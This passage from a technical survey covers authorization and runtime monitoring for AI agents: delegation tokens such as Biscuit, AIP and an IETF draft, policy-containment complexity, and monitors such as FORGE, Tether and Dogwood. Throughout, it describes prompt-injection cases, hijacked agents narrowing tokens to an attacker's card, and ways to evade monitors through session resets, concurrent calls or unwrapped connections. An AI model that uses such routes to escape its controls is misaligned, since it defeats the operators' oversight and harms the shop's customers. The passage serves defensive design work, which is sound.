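The enforcement point needs K to check a token, and anyone with K can also create tokens, so Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, calls every verifier of macaroons a potential forger. That may be acceptable inside one shop, but not if an outside payment company has to verify the tokens. A macaroon is also normally a bearer token, which Madden, in *Least privilege with less effort*, compares to a password because anyone who knows its value can use it. Madden (2018), in *Non-bearer macaroons*, proposed that the holder add a last condition containing a hash of the request and a timestamp, so that a thief who intercepts that copy can at most repeat the same request.

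### Biscuit and its scoping rules

Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with digital signatures and writes the conditions in Datalog. A token is a series of blocks. The shop signs block 0, which includes the public half of a new key pair, and gives the supervisor the private half. The supervisor uses that private key to sign block 1, which includes another new public key. It gives the sub-agent both blocks and the newest private key, but keeps the one it used. The sub-agent cannot remove block 1, because presenting block 0 alone requires the key that the supervisor kept. A verifier needs only the shop's public key, so it can check tokens but cannot create them.

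```
// Block 0, from the shop
right("issue_refund", "EU");
check if cents($c), $c > 0, $c <= 50000;
check if time($t), $t < 1800;

// Block 1, from the supervisor
check if order($o), $o == 4471;
check if cents($c), $c <= 5000;
check if time($t), $t < 1410;
```

The enforcement point supplies facts about the call, such as `cents(3500)`, and a rule that allows the call if a `right` covers the tool and the order's region. Every check in every block must also pass.

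A check passes if at least one fact satisfies it, so an attacker could try to pass a check by adding a false fact. Suppose the sub-agent requests $480 and appends a block 2 containing the invented fact `cents(10)`. If block 1 could read that fact, the invented 10 cents would satisfy its limit of 5,000 cents, and the payment service would pay out $480. Biscuit prevents this with scoping rules. By default, a block's rules and checks can read facts only from block 0, the enforcement point and the block itself. The enforcement point's own rules also ignore facts from later blocks. A rule's author can choose to trust blocks signed with a particular key as well, but the sub-agent cannot make that choice for the author.

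Negation adds a less obvious danger. Suppose an order is on hold if the customer has disputed it and nobody has cleared it, and the shop refuses refunds for orders on hold. A holder who can add `cleared(4471)` removes the hold and gains a refund. With negation, leaving a fact out can also widen access. Under the rule "allow unless someone has revoked the grant", a holder who must supply the revocation record can keep access by withholding it. In Datalog without "not", a missing fact can only cause a refusal. A policy that uses "not" is therefore safe only if the negated facts are ones the holder can neither add nor withhold, such as the enforcement point's own records.

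### AIP's chained tokens

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit for delegation between agents. It adds a way to find an agent's public key and rules for sending tokens over the protocols agents use. A long-lived agent publishes its key under a web domain. A sub-agent created for one task needs no registration, because its identifier is its public key.

An AIP chain begins with an authority block, in which the shop would state the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of hand-offs. Each hand-off adds a delegation block that names both agents, narrows the authority and gives a reason, such as "damaged lamp, order 4471". Verifiers reject an empty reason. The agent that finishes the work may add a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost. The completion block is only the agent's own account of its work unless the delegating agent or an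 outside verifier also signs it.

AIP generates checks from four templates, for the tool, the budget, the number of hand-offs and the time, so that users don't have to write Datalog. None of the templates covers an order number, so the refund needs a check from AIP's more expressive "Standard" profile, which allows set membership but no recursion. The "Advanced" profile allows full Datalog for up to 1,000 iterations, including "cross-block fact derivation". A policy author who uses that feature has to make sure that facts from later blocks cannot satisfy earlier checks.

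AIP's budget would not stop the $480 refund either. Prakash defines the budget as a ceiling declared in the token, and during a call the verifier checks only that this figure is not negative, so the shop would need a separate check on the amount in the call. In Prakash's own tests, the Python and Rust implementations rejected all 100 attempts to add a tool, raise the budget or extend the expiry.

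### The cost of comparing two policies

If the sub-agent's token states a complete new policy, the engine has to look for a counterexample, a request that the sub-agent's policy allows and the supervisor's forbids. How hard this search is depends on what the policies can contain.

| Policies built from | How to test containment | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals and finite sets | compare the endpoints and look up each element | linear with suitable indexes |
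| Boolean conditions | search for a combination that only the child allows | coNP-complete |
| Conjunctive queries | search for a mapping from the parent's variables to the child's terms | NP-complete |
| Regular expressions | compare the automata that recognize them | PSPACE-complete |
| Recursive Datalog | no procedure works in every case | undecidable |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For intervals, the test takes two comparisons. The range $0 to $50 lies within $0 to $500 because its minimum is no lower and its maximum is no higher. A policy that limits several fields independently needs one such test per field.

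Boolean conditions combine yes-or-no tests with "and", "or" and "not". If the child's policy allows everything, checking containment means checking whether the parent's formula is true for every combination of answers, which is a coNP-complete problem. Thirty independent tests have about a billion combinations. A counterexample is quick to check, but there may be no short proof that none exists. SMT solvers can often settle such questions without trying every combination.

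A conjunctive query is a single rule that joins facts, without recursion, "or" or "not". Suppose the two agents have these rules:

```
% Supervisor: some manager covers the order's region
allow(O) :- order_in(O, R), covers(M, R).

% Sub-agent: Dana covers the EU, and the customer has paid
allow(O) :- order_in(O, eu), covers(dana, eu), paid(O).
```

Replacing R with `eu` and M with `dana` turns every condition of the supervisor's rule into a condition of the sub-agent's, so any order that satisfies the sub-agent's rule also satisfies the supervisor's. Chandra and Merlin proved in 1977 that containment holds exactly when such a mapping exists, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. But checking a given mapping is fast, so the supervisor could find the mapping once and attach it to the token.

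Regular expressions describe patterns in text, such as permitted file paths. The usual way to compare them is to build automata, and an expression with *n* symbols may need an automaton with up to about 2<sup>n</sup> states. The comparison problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) avoids this by allowing a wildcard only as the last part of a dotted name. The name `crm.*` covers `crm.read` but not `crmx.read`, and comparing the opening characters is enough to decide this.

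Shmueli proved that containment is undecidable for recursive Datalog by encoding context-free grammars, the rules that describe nested structures such as brackets, as Datalog programs. No procedure can decide whether one grammar produces every text that another does. The shop could still compare two Datalog policies on today's data by computing everything each one allows, but the result would stop being reliable as soon as an order or a grant changed.

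### Typed constraints

OAuth, a widely used framework for giving applications limited access to accounts, already lets a client exchange a token for a narrower one. But the client normally has to contact an authorization server at every hand-off, and the record of earlier holders is only informational. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) proposes that the holder create the narrower token itself. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation.

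The draft keeps containment cheap by limiting what a token can express. Each tool argument has a typed constraint, such as an exact value, a numeric range, a list of permitted or excluded values, or a wildcard that accepts anything. The refund could look like this:

| Field | Supervisor's token | Sub-agent's token | Why the narrowing is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | any value | exactly 4471 | every constraint fits within a wildcard |
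| region | exactly "EU" | exactly "EU" | the values are identical |
| amount | above 0, at most 500 | above 0, at most 50 | neither bound is looser |
| card | any value | exactly the card that paid for order 4471 | every constraint fits within a wildcard |
| expiry | 18:00 | 14:10 | the child expires no later |

The sub-agent sends both tokens with its call, and the enforcement point works through the chain.

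1. It verifies the signature on the supervisor's token with the shop's public key.
2. It verifies the sub-agent's token with the supervisor's public key, which the supervisor's token contains. The sub-agent's token must also contain a hash of that particular parent, so nobody can attach it to a different grant that the supervisor holds.
3. It checks the number of hand-offs and the expiry times, then compares the constraints field by field.
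4. It tests the call against the sub-agent's token. The order, region and card match, and $35 is within the range.
5. It verifies a fresh signature that the sub-agent made for this call, which covers the tool's name and all the arguments. Only the holder of the sub-agent's private key can produce it.

The ten-minute hand-off at 17:55 would fail at step 3. When a tool has any constraints, the enforcement point also rejects a call that leaves out a listed argument or contains an unlisted one. The child must therefore list exactly the same arguments as its parent. If the supervisor's token did not list the card, neither agent could specify a card in a call.

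This version of the refund is vulnerable because the call itself supplies the region, so a hijacked supervisor could label an American order "EU". The draft leaves it to the tool to connect the arguments to the right resource. Listing every EU order in the token would avoid the problem, but 20,000 order numbers would exceed the recommended limit of 64 KB.

The comparison rules sometimes reject a child that is narrower than its parent. A list containing only 10 and 20 lies within the range 0 to 50, but the draft has no rule for comparing a list with a range, so verification fails. If the parent allows "0 to 50, or 50 to 100", a child that allows 0 to 80 also fails, because neither of the parent's options covers it alone. Checking whether several options together cover a child can be as hard as comparing Boolean conditions once there are many fields. These false rejections inconvenience legitimate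 agents but don't give an attacker any extra authority.

In the draft, when a parent combines several constraints on one argument with "and", each must match a different constraint in the child. The sample code tries the possible pairings one after another, which can take exponential time. The draft also permits a standard matching algorithm, which finishes in polynomial time and is safer when an attacker may have written the token.

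Developers can register richer constraints, including some based on Cedar, but each needs a comparison method that always finishes, gives the same result in every implementation and never accepts a child constraint wider than its parent. The method must not depend on solving a problem that is intractable in general. Niyikiza allows "proof-carrying tokens", which would suit conjunctive queries because the supervisor could attach the mapping to the token.

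An enforcement point with the whole chain could skip these comparisons and test each call against every token in the chain. This would amount to adding conditions and be just as safe. But with the comparisons, the sub-agent can verify the chain when it receives it, before starting work, and the last token alone shows everything the sub-agent may do.

### The replay objection

Niyikiza announced the draft on the IETF's OAuth mailing list on 15 June 2026. Neil Madden (2026), who has contributed to OAuth standards, replied the same day that it lacked the "backtracking resistance" of macaroons. A macaroon's holder replaces the old tag when adding a condition. In the draft, creating a child token removes nothing, so the parent token remains valid. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from replaying a parent token, since the sub-agent receives a copy of the supervisor's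 token so that the enforcement point can verify the chain.

Niki Niyikiza (2026) answered that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because a supervisor often creates several narrower tokens for different sub-agents and still needs its own authority. Every token is tied to a key, and using it requires a fresh signature with that key. If the sub-agent presented the supervisor's token and asked for $480, the enforcement point would refuse because the sub-agent could not produce the supervisor's signature.

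This answers the objection if each agent has its own private key and keeps it secret, as the draft assumes. If the shop's software gives every agent the same key, the sub-agent can use the supervisor's full authority. Niyikiza conceded that the tokens lack the protection that macaroons get from replacing the tag, and promised to add the comparison to the draft. However, a thief who copies a macaroon can normally use it without any key.

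With the recommended clock tolerance, someone who captures the sub-agent's signed call for $35 could replay it for roughly a minute. For payments and other irreversible actions, the draft therefore requires enforcement points to record the identifiers of signed calls and reject repeats, so a refund service has to keep some state as well as check signatures.

Discussion of the draft continued in November, with replies about a second revision and an invitation to a side meeting (IETF list archive, 2026).

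### Simpler orderings

AGENTCAP's field-by-field test is the most restrictive of these comparisons. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write it as a relation τ′ ⊑ τ between a child token τ′ and its parent τ:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

Here *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry and *d* the number of further hand-offs allowed. The relation is transitive, so if every token fits its parent, the last one fits the first. Because *d* must fall with each hand-off, a token with *d* = 3 allows at most three. The gateway checks every signature and comparison in the chain, from the last token back to the first.

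Since the resource cannot be narrowed, the shop could have the policy engine issue the supervisor a token for order 4471 alone, which the supervisor could then delegate. The $50 limit would still have to come from another rule, because the token has no field for an amount. In controlled tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

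In Asor's design, the software that creates a token computes the most authority that both the parent's authority and the request allow. If the supervisor may refund $500 until 18:00 and the request is for $600 until 18:05, the child gets $500 until 18:00. Every token made this way stays within the parent's authority, but the enforcement point still repeats the comparison, because a hijacked agent could sign a token without following the procedure. Asor's child tokens may also constrain fields that the parent left open, whereas Niyikiza's rules forbid this once a tool has any constraints.

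### One budget and several children

All these guarantees concern one child and its parent, so they don't limit what several children can do together. Suppose the shop caps the supervisor's refunds at $500 a day, and the supervisor gives two sub-agents the right to refund up to $500 a day each. Neither child's limit is higher than the parent's, but together they can pay out $1,000 a day. If the supervisor creates ten sub-agents and each of those creates ten more, all with the same limit, those last 100 agents can pay out $50,000 a day.

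Adding a condition such as "at most $500 so far" doesn't help unless all the agents draw on the same total. AGENTCAP's comparison *b*′ ≤ *b* has the same gap, because it accepts two children with ten calls each under a parent with ten. Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. Asor's draft limits the length of a chain but not the number of children, and Niyikiza's does not restrict how often an agent may use a permitted call. In *Comment on OAuth WG Recharter*, a June 2026 message to the OAuth list, Knowles (2026) named "exhaustible authority" as a missing primitive.

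The supervisor could divide the money in advance, with $250 for each sub-agent. This works if the supervisor is honest, though one sub-agent may run out while the other has money left. A hijacked supervisor could sign ten tokens for $250 each, and an enforcement point that checks one chain at a time would accept them all. A reliable limit needs a shared counter, which the enforcement points update before they allow a refund. The check then depends on current records, even if the token itself is quick to verify.

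### Revocation and long chains

Revocation also depends on current records. A token that an enforcement point can verify without contacting anyone will keep working until it expires, even if the shop discovers at 14:03 that the supervisor is following a planted email. Niyikiza accepts this limitation in the draft and recommends short lifetimes, ideally no longer than a single tool call for the last token in a chain. Prakash also prefers lifetimes under one hour over a revocation service, although an agent may publish a list of revoked credentials.

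Asor lets each token refer to a status list, which enforcement points can download and keep. If they refresh it every minute, a revoked token may keep working for up to a minute, or until it expires if that is sooner. Asor leaves it to local policy whether revoking a parent token also revokes its descendants. AGENTCAP checks for revocation at every hop, so revoking the supervisor's token immediately invalidates the sub-agent's. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another IETF draft, also specifies real-time revocation that cascades to descendants. Asor describes this online approach as complementary to offline verification, which must still check the signatures and the narrowing.

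Longer chains mean larger tokens. A macaroon grows only by the text of its new conditions, since each new tag replaces the last. Prakash measured 340 to 380 bytes for each extra AIP block, which brought a token with five hand-offs to about 2.2 KB in Python and 2.4 KB in Rust. Verification time also grew linearly. Niyikiza's tokens typically take 1 to 4 KB each, so even a chain of two often exceeds the 4 to 8 KB that common web proxies accept in a request header. The draft recommends sending the chain in the request body. Its recommended limit of 256 KB per chain leaves room for only four tokens of the maximum size.

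Each hand-off also adds an agent whose choices the enforcement point has to trust. Prakash's default limit is three hand-offs, and Asor suggests about five. Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent in the middle can narrow a token in a way that serves the attacker. In the refund example, the supervisor's token allows refunds to any card. If the supervisor follows a planted email and narrows the token to the attacker's card, every comparison succeeds, and the sub-agent receives a valid token that can send refunds only to the attacker.

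## Rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions

Even a narrow policy can miss a leak if it is applied to each call separately. Suppose an agent at the shop emails the file `report.txt` to an outside courier at 10:00. The file lists late parcels, so the email is harmless. At 10:05 the agent reads a confidential customer list and copies it into `report.txt`. At 10:10 it sends the email again, with the same recipient, text and file name. The second email leaks the customer list, but an engine that decides from the call alone has to allow both or deny both, because the calls are identical.

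*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of file uploads and a monitor that allows the first and denies the second. Cedar can't do this alone, because it always gives the same answer for the same request and data. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), audits and automated analysis rely on that property. A Cedar policy could check whether the shop's records mark `report.txt` as confidential, but another program would have to add the mark after the 10:05 copy. Several systems from 2026 do this kind of tracking, and they differ in how much of the agent's history they keep.

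### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor follows one run of an agent and can block the next action. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so after finitely many actions, and no later actions can repair the violation. The monitor enforces the policy by blocking the action that would break it.

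The rule "Never email outsiders after reading the customer list" is a safety property, because once the agent sends such an email, no later action can undo the violation. A daily limit of $500 on refunds is another.

As Sistla and colleagues note, this excludes liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. An example is "every customer with a damaged item eventually gets a refund". However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come, so no finite record shows a violation. With a deadline, a monitor could detect the violation, but a monitor that only blocks calls still couldn't make the agent issue the refund.

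The monitor also cannot enforce hyperproperties, which compare several possible runs. For example, the shop might require that the agent's emails be the same whatever the customer list contained. The monitor has no record of what the agent would have written with a different list. It can instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as denying every outside email once the agent has read the list. This stops the agent from leaking the list by email but also blocks outside emails unrelated to the list.

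### FORGE's event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that stores the history of a run as a graph and checks it with Datalog rules. FORGE wraps the functions that an agent framework uses to call its model and tools, as well as two common libraries for web requests. The wrappers record each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and hold back each security-sensitive action until the policy engine has decided whether to allow it.

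An edge from event *u* to event *v* means that *u* may have influenced *v*. FORGE has no access to the model's internals, so it treats each of the model's messages as dependent on every message in the model's input. This can add unnecessary edges that lead to unnecessary denials, but leaving out a necessary edge could let a leak go undetected.

The graph handles several agents better than a single log does. If agent B reads a secret file and agent A sends an email a second later, a log lists the read before the email. The graph has a path from the read to the email only if information passed from B to A in between. Without that path, B's read doesn't affect whether A may send the email.

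When an agent attempts an action, FORGE gives the Datalog engine facts about the events and their dependencies, along with facts about the organization, such as which files are sensitive, which roles a user has and which addresses are external.

### A toxic flow, step by step

In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address.

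| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| v1 | The user asks for the summary |
| v2 | The agent calls the tool that reads the vendor's document |
| v3 | The tool returns the document, including the planted instruction |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool again to read an internal file |
| v5 | The tool returns the file's sensitive contents |
| v6 | The agent tries to send an email to the outside address |

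The policy denies an outside email if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it. In the notation of the refund rules, it looks like this:

```
% Influence of untrusted text
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

% Influence of sensitive data
secret(E) :- sensitive(E).
secret(E) :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).

% Toxic flow
deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
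```

These facts are enough to decide the email:

```
untrusted(v3).        sensitive(v5).        external_send(v6).
depends_on(v4, v3).   depends_on(v5, v4).   depends_on(v6, v5).
```

The engine applies the rules in rounds.

1. It derives `tainted(v3)` and `secret(v5)` directly from the facts.
2. The agent had read the vendor's document before it requested the internal file, so the engine derives `tainted(v4)`. It also derives `secret(v6)`, because the email depends on the file's contents.
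3. The file's contents came from a tainted request, which gives `tainted(v5)`.
4. The email depends on v5, which gives `tainted(v6)`.
5. All three conditions of the last rule now hold for v6, so the engine derives `deny(v6)` and FORGE blocks the email.

If the agent had sent the same email between v3 and v4, the engine would have derived `tainted` for it but not `secret`, so the rule would not have denied it. The two recursive rules follow influence through any number of messages, tools and agents. As with the hand-off rule, evaluation still takes polynomial time for fixed rules.

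FORGE denies an action if the engine derives `deny`, even if it also derives `allow`. If the engine derives only `allow`, FORGE allows the action, and if it derives neither, the operator's default applies. The agent receives an explanation of each denial and can try another way to finish the task.

Once the agent has both v3 and v5 in its history, this policy denies every outside email, even a harmless one. Palumbo and colleagues also wrote a finer policy that checks the individual arguments of a call. If untrusted text may have influenced an email, the recipient's address must come from the user's request or another trusted source. Another rule denies the call when the address is missing, because an empty field contains no untrusted address and would otherwise pass.

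### Waiting until the graph is up to date

FORGE's policy engine runs several workers, each with its own copy of the graph. If the agent reads the internal file and immediately tries to send the email, a worker may not have received event v5 yet. It would find no sensitive data in its copy and allow the leak. FORGE prevents this by numbering the updates to the graph.

1. FORGE finds the message that led to the attempted action and the number of the last update that the action depends on.
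2. The worker waits until its copy includes that update. If the action depends on update 812 and the copy has reached 810, the worker waits for two more.
3. The worker collects the facts about the action, the caller and the graph. The policy engine verifies the caller's credential itself, so the agent's software can't claim a false identity.
4. The worker evaluates the rules and returns the verdict.

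This works only if FORGE records each event before another event can use it. A wrapped function that starts several tasks in parallel may break this condition because its tasks can exchange messages that FORGE hasn't recorded. An agent that opens a raw network connection bypasses the wrappers. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the recorded facts are accurate.

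### Counters, prerequisites and forbidden combinations

Many rules need far less history. To enforce a limit of five calls, the engine needs only a count, which it doesn't have to store itself. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.cedar.cedar_authorization* describes an add-on, part of a toolkit for building agents, that counts an agent's calls and passes the count to Cedar with each request. The add-on saves the count with the agent's state, so recreating the add-on doesn't reset it. Sharing one instance among several agents mixes up their counts.

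A prerequisite requires one action before another. In AGENTCAP's sample policy for a bank, an agent can send money only if it already holds a valid token for looking up the balance in the same session. The token shows that the engine authorized the lookup, but not that the lookup succeeded or what it returned.

Prerequisites offer little protection against a hijacked agent that can meet them itself. A sample policy from AWS allows a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. An agent following instructions in a planted email could look up the attacker's account first, if the lookup tool permits it. A manager's approval is a stronger prerequisite, provided the agent can't produce it.

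The event graph can also enforce the order of steps. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' policies, a coding agent can publish code only after a security scan has passed. The scan has to depend on every recent edit, so a scan from before the latest edit doesn't count. Another rule blocks further editing once unscanned edits total more than 1,000 lines.

AGENTCAP can also forbid combinations of permissions, such as access to sensitive data together with outside communication. It refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in that session. Unlike the toxic-flow rule, this check does not consider whether data passed from one tool to the other. AGENTCAP converts a ban on combining three groups of permissions into a ban on combining any two of them. If the three groups were untrusted documents, sensitive files and outside email, an agent could not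 hold permissions for both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, even if it never asked to send an email.

These rules can conflict. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that no agent could delete a customer, because an exclusion rule contradicted the prerequisite for deletion. Their analyzer found the mistake before deployment by checking the policy's rules together, including all 28 pairs of capabilities.

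AGENTCAP also summarizes an agent's past behavior in a trust score between 0 and 1. By default the score starts at 0.8. Each denial or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27, after which AGENTCAP revokes all the agent's permissions. The sample bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With the default settings, a single mistaken call would block payments until 79 normal outcomes had restored the score.

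### Labels that travel with data

Tether, Sistla and colleagues' monitor for agents that run shell commands, keeps a security label for each file instead of a full history. The labels in their example policy run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Tether's state has three parts:

*S* = ⟨*T*, *P*, σ⟩

*T* is the label of everything the model has read so far, *P* is the agent's privilege level (ordinary user or administrator), and σ gives the labels of files and network addresses. ⊔ means the higher of two labels.

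| Action | Change |
|---|---|
| Read file *r* into the model's context | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) |
| Write from the context to file *r* | σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
| Copy file *r* to file *s* | σ(*s*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ the label of *s*'s folder |
| Upload file *r* | none |

A rule can then compare labels, with ⊑ meaning "no higher than":

```
rule outside_upload:
  on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if (Taint ⊔ σ[src, content]) ⊑ Public
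  then allow else deny
```

Suppose the agent at the shop sends its report as an upload. At 10:00 `report.txt` and *T* are both Public, so Tether allows the upload. If the agent then uses a shell command to copy the customer list into the file, the file becomes Sensitive and Tether denies a second upload. The label follows the data through any number of temporary files. *T* is still Public because the model never received the contents of the list, so the agent can still send Public files. If the agent had read the list into its context, *T* would have become Sensitive and the rule would have blocked every later upload.

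A shell command doesn't come with a list of its effects, so Tether runs it in a sandbox, observes what it reads and writes, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first.

Policies can build on one another. If policy A *requires* policy B, then B must also allow every action that A allows. If A *grants* B, then B can allow an action only when none of A's own rules applies to it. Sistla and colleagues wrote this language in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved four general properties:

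- Adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial by another rule.
- No rule or grant can override a required policy.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A denied action leaves all labels and privileges unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of one complete policy for runs of any length. One is that if the model's context contains no Secret data at the start, none ever enters it. The proofs use induction. Each property holds at the start and every allowed action preserves it, so it holds after any number of actions. The theorems cover reads, copies and uploads as the language defines them. If the sandbox fails to detect a copy, the file keeps the wrong label and the proofs give no protection.

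Labels contain no times or totals, so Tether can't currently express "at most three refunds an hour". Sistla and colleagues mention action counts and rate limits as possible extensions.

### Event histories in Dogwood

Dogwood is designed for rules about times and totals. Marc Brooker, Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan of Amazon Web Services released it in August 2026. It extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's recorded tool calls and their outcomes, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Adapted to the shop, an example from AWS's *Temporal policies* becomes:

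```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"approve_refund"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.order: context.input.order,
      input.cents: context.input.cents,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The agent may issue a refund if the history contains an approval from the past hour for the same order and amount. The interpreter looks for this approval and passes the result to Cedar as an extra value. Cedar then decides as usual. Other operators count matching events, add up their values, or test whether a condition has held since an earlier event.

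`formerly` tests only whether an approval exists, so one approval would permit several identical refunds within the hour. A condition that counts refunds on the order could prevent this. AWS includes the current request in such counts, so the limit must be one, because a limit of zero would deny every refund.

AWS's hosted version, part of its AgentCore service, keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts with no record of earlier actions, such as refunds or file reads, so an agent that can choose the identifier can reset its limits. The operator can also reset them by accident, because adding or changing a temporal policy ends the sessions in progress.

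Dogwood is poorly suited to following data through many files. Sistla and colleagues point out that its policies can trace only a fixed number of copies, because they have no labels that travel with the data. AWS also limits each policy to three temporal operators. According to InfoQ, the team created a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis can't handle temporal conditions.

### The cost of a longer run

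| Form of memory | What it stores | Work for each check as the run gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | one number for each limit | constant |
| Prerequisites and forbidden combinations (AGENTCAP) | tokens held in the session | grows with the number of tokens held |
| Labels (Tether) | labels for the context and each file | constant for a simple action, though storage grows with the number of files |
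| Event history (Dogwood) | calls and outcomes, with their times | can grow with the length of the log |
| Event graph (FORGE) | events and their dependencies | grows with the part of the graph that leads to the action |

AGENTCAP's check for forbidden combinations took a median of 0.6 microseconds in its designers' tests. AWS limits the work Dogwood must do by capping each condition's lookback at 24 hours, but a busy agent can make many calls in a day.

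FORGE's graph can grow quadratically with the number of messages. If each of *n* messages depends on all the earlier ones, the graph has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, which is 4,950 for 100 messages and 499,500 for 1,000. An engine that re-evaluated the whole graph at every message, following each edge once, would process about 167 million edges over 1,000 messages. FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond on customer-service tasks, but these figures suggest why Palumbo and colleagues propose incremental evaluation for long runs. An incremental engine would keep its earlier conclusions and compute only the effects of new events. For the toxic-flow rules, it could store two labels with each event and calculate a new event's labels from the events it directly depends on.

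### Concurrent calls

Agents often make several tool calls at once, which can defeat a spending limit. InfoQ recounts an example from the Dogwood announcement in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 limit. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so the engine allows all three. Changing one word in the policy, from `response` to `request`, makes it add up requests instead. The total then reaches $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the engine denies the third transfer.

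Counting requests isn't enough if several enforcement points share the limit. Suppose the total is $2,000 and two enforcement points each receive a request to transfer another $2,000. If both read the total before either updates it, each calculates a new total of $4,000 and allows the transfer, so the agent spends $6,000. The shared counter has to check the limit and record the new amount in one indivisible step, so simultaneous requests may have to wait for each other. It also has to subtract the amount if a transfer fails, or failed transfers will gradually use up the limit.

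Prerequisites have a less dangerous timing problem. If an agent requests an approval and the refund that requires it at the same time, the engine may check the refund before recording the approval and deny the refund. AWS therefore recommends waiting for the first response before sending a call that depends on it.

### Uncertain facts

The rules so far treat each fact as either true or false, but some facts come from a classifier that can be wrong. One policy from Palumbo and colleagues uses a language model to check whether a reply about someone's availability also reveals the reason, such as a medical appointment. If the model fails to detect the reason, FORGE lets the private information through.

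The simplest remedy is to treat a fact as true when its probability passes a threshold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent is about to send an outside service a request based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of containing protected information and the second 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor treats both as free of protected information and allows the request. But the probability that at least one of them contains protected information could be as high as 0.70.

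The exact figure depends on how the two facts are related. Let *p*<sub>10</sub> be the probability that only the first message is sensitive, *p*<sub>01</sub> that only the second is, *p*<sub>11</sub> that both are, and *p*<sub>00</sub> that neither is. The worst case is the solution of a linear program, which maximizes a sum under linear conditions:

maximize *p*<sub>10</sub> + *p*<sub>01</sub> + *p*<sub>11</sub>

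subject to *p*<sub>10</sub> + *p*<sub>11</sub> = 0.45, *p*<sub>01</sub> + *p*<sub>11</sub> = 0.25, and all four probabilities being at least 0 and adding up to 1.

The probability that at least one of the two messages is sensitive is highest, at 0.70, when they are never sensitive together. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If the second were sensitive only when the first was, it would be 0.45. A monitor that denies actions with a risk above 0.5 would block the request in the first two cases. Since it has no information about which case applies, it uses 0.70 and may block a request whose actual risk is within the limit.

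When a leak requires several failures, assuming they are independent can understate the risk. Suppose two redaction tools each miss a customer's name in 10% of documents. Both miss it in 1% of documents if their failures are independent, but in 10% if the same documents confuse both tools. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore make no assumption about how facts are related unless the operator supplies one.

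The exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of true and false facts, or about a million variables for 20 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller optimization that considers facts only individually and in pairs, so its size grows polynomially with the number of facts. Its answer is never lower than the true worst case, so any action that passes the smaller test would also pass the exact one. However, the smaller test can deny some actions that the exact one would allow.

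The operator also has to estimate how often each tool fails. A tool that makes no mistakes in 100 independent tests could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use upper limits like this instead of the observed rate. They also assume that attackers can't make failures more likely, either because the tool receives only trusted input or because it is robust to manipulation. Otherwise, an attacker could word a planted email so that the classifier misses it, and the failure rate measured on ordinary documents would no longer apply.

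## Comparing and verifying policies by computer proof

A policy engine enforces any mistakes in its policy, so the shop needs to find them before its agents start work. Testing sample requests helps, but even the sub-agent's short policy covers more combinations of amount, time and stored data than anyone could test. For Cedar policies, a program can prove a statement about all combinations at once, such as that the sub-agent's policy allows nothing the supervisor's forbids. The program translates both policies into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable.

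### How a policy becomes a formula

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that every policy that passes its validator can be translated exactly into a formula. Their compiler takes the policy and the schema, which describes the types of data the shop stores, and builds the formula in four steps.

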